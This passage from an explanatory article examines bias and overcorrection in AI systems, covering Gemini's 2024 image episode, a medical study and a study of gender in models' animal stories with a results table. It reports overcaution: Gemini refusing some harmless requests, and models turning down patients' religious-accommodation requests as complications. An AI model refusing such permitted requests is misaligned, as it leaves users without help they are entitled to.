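The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who uses GPT-4o over the internet can't apply it. The test compares identical CVs, for which equal treatment is clearly right. But if women have less impressive CVs because past employers wouldn't promote them, a perfectly edited model will still select fewer women for interviews.

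### Overcorrection

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini generated pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform when users asked for German soldiers from 1943. Google then stopped it from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

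The goal was reasonable for many requests. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, a system that shows only white men leaves out most of the world's doctors. But Google had applied something like demographic parity without considering how much a request already implied about people's appearance. The soldiers' appearance could largely be inferred from the date and the army, whereas the word "doctor" implies very little about what someone looks like.

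The gaps in favour of Black and female applicants that Karvonen and Marks found may be another overcorrection, though their experiment doesn't show what caused them. Jia and colleagues suspect that models also overcorrect in medical decisions involving religion. In their study, models often turned down patients' requests for religious accommodations, such as a special diet, and described them as complications. The researchers think safety training taught the models to treat religion as a risky subject.

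Avoiding a subject can also hide a bias. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which a talking animal of unstated sex says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The researchers collected 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal and checked which pronouns the models used. About 1,300 people had already completed the river version. The table gives the percentage of stories.

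| Writer | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 62.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2 | 11.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 40.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 62.7 | 35.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2 | 27.9 | 71.9 |

When the models did give an animal a sex, it was male 95% of the time, compared with 75% for people. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, wrote more male characters and fewer female ones than GPT-4o. Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. The fairer comparison uses only the river stories, where the rates were 2.8% for the models and 13.4% for people, a difference of about five times. The people were readers of *The Pudding*, an online publication, and may not be typical.

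In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that companies are using neutral language to avoid gender bias and have nearly erased female animals as a result. The stories about cats and birds support this. People made cats female more often than any other animal, but the models mostly avoided giving cats or birds a sex.

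The comparison between models fits her explanation less well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used the least neutral language and wrote mostly male characters and hardly any female ones. If the other models became less neutral, they might just write more male bears. "It" is also an ordinary English word for an animal, so some of the neutral language may come directly from the training text.

Finkley and colleagues want developers to spread characters more evenly across genders instead of avoiding the subject. This does not reduce accuracy for a talking bear, which has no true sex. A request for a picture of a typical chief executive is harder, because most chief executives are men and the user may want either an accurate picture of business today or a wider range of people. A developer has to decide which to provide before anyone can judge whether a correction has gone too far.
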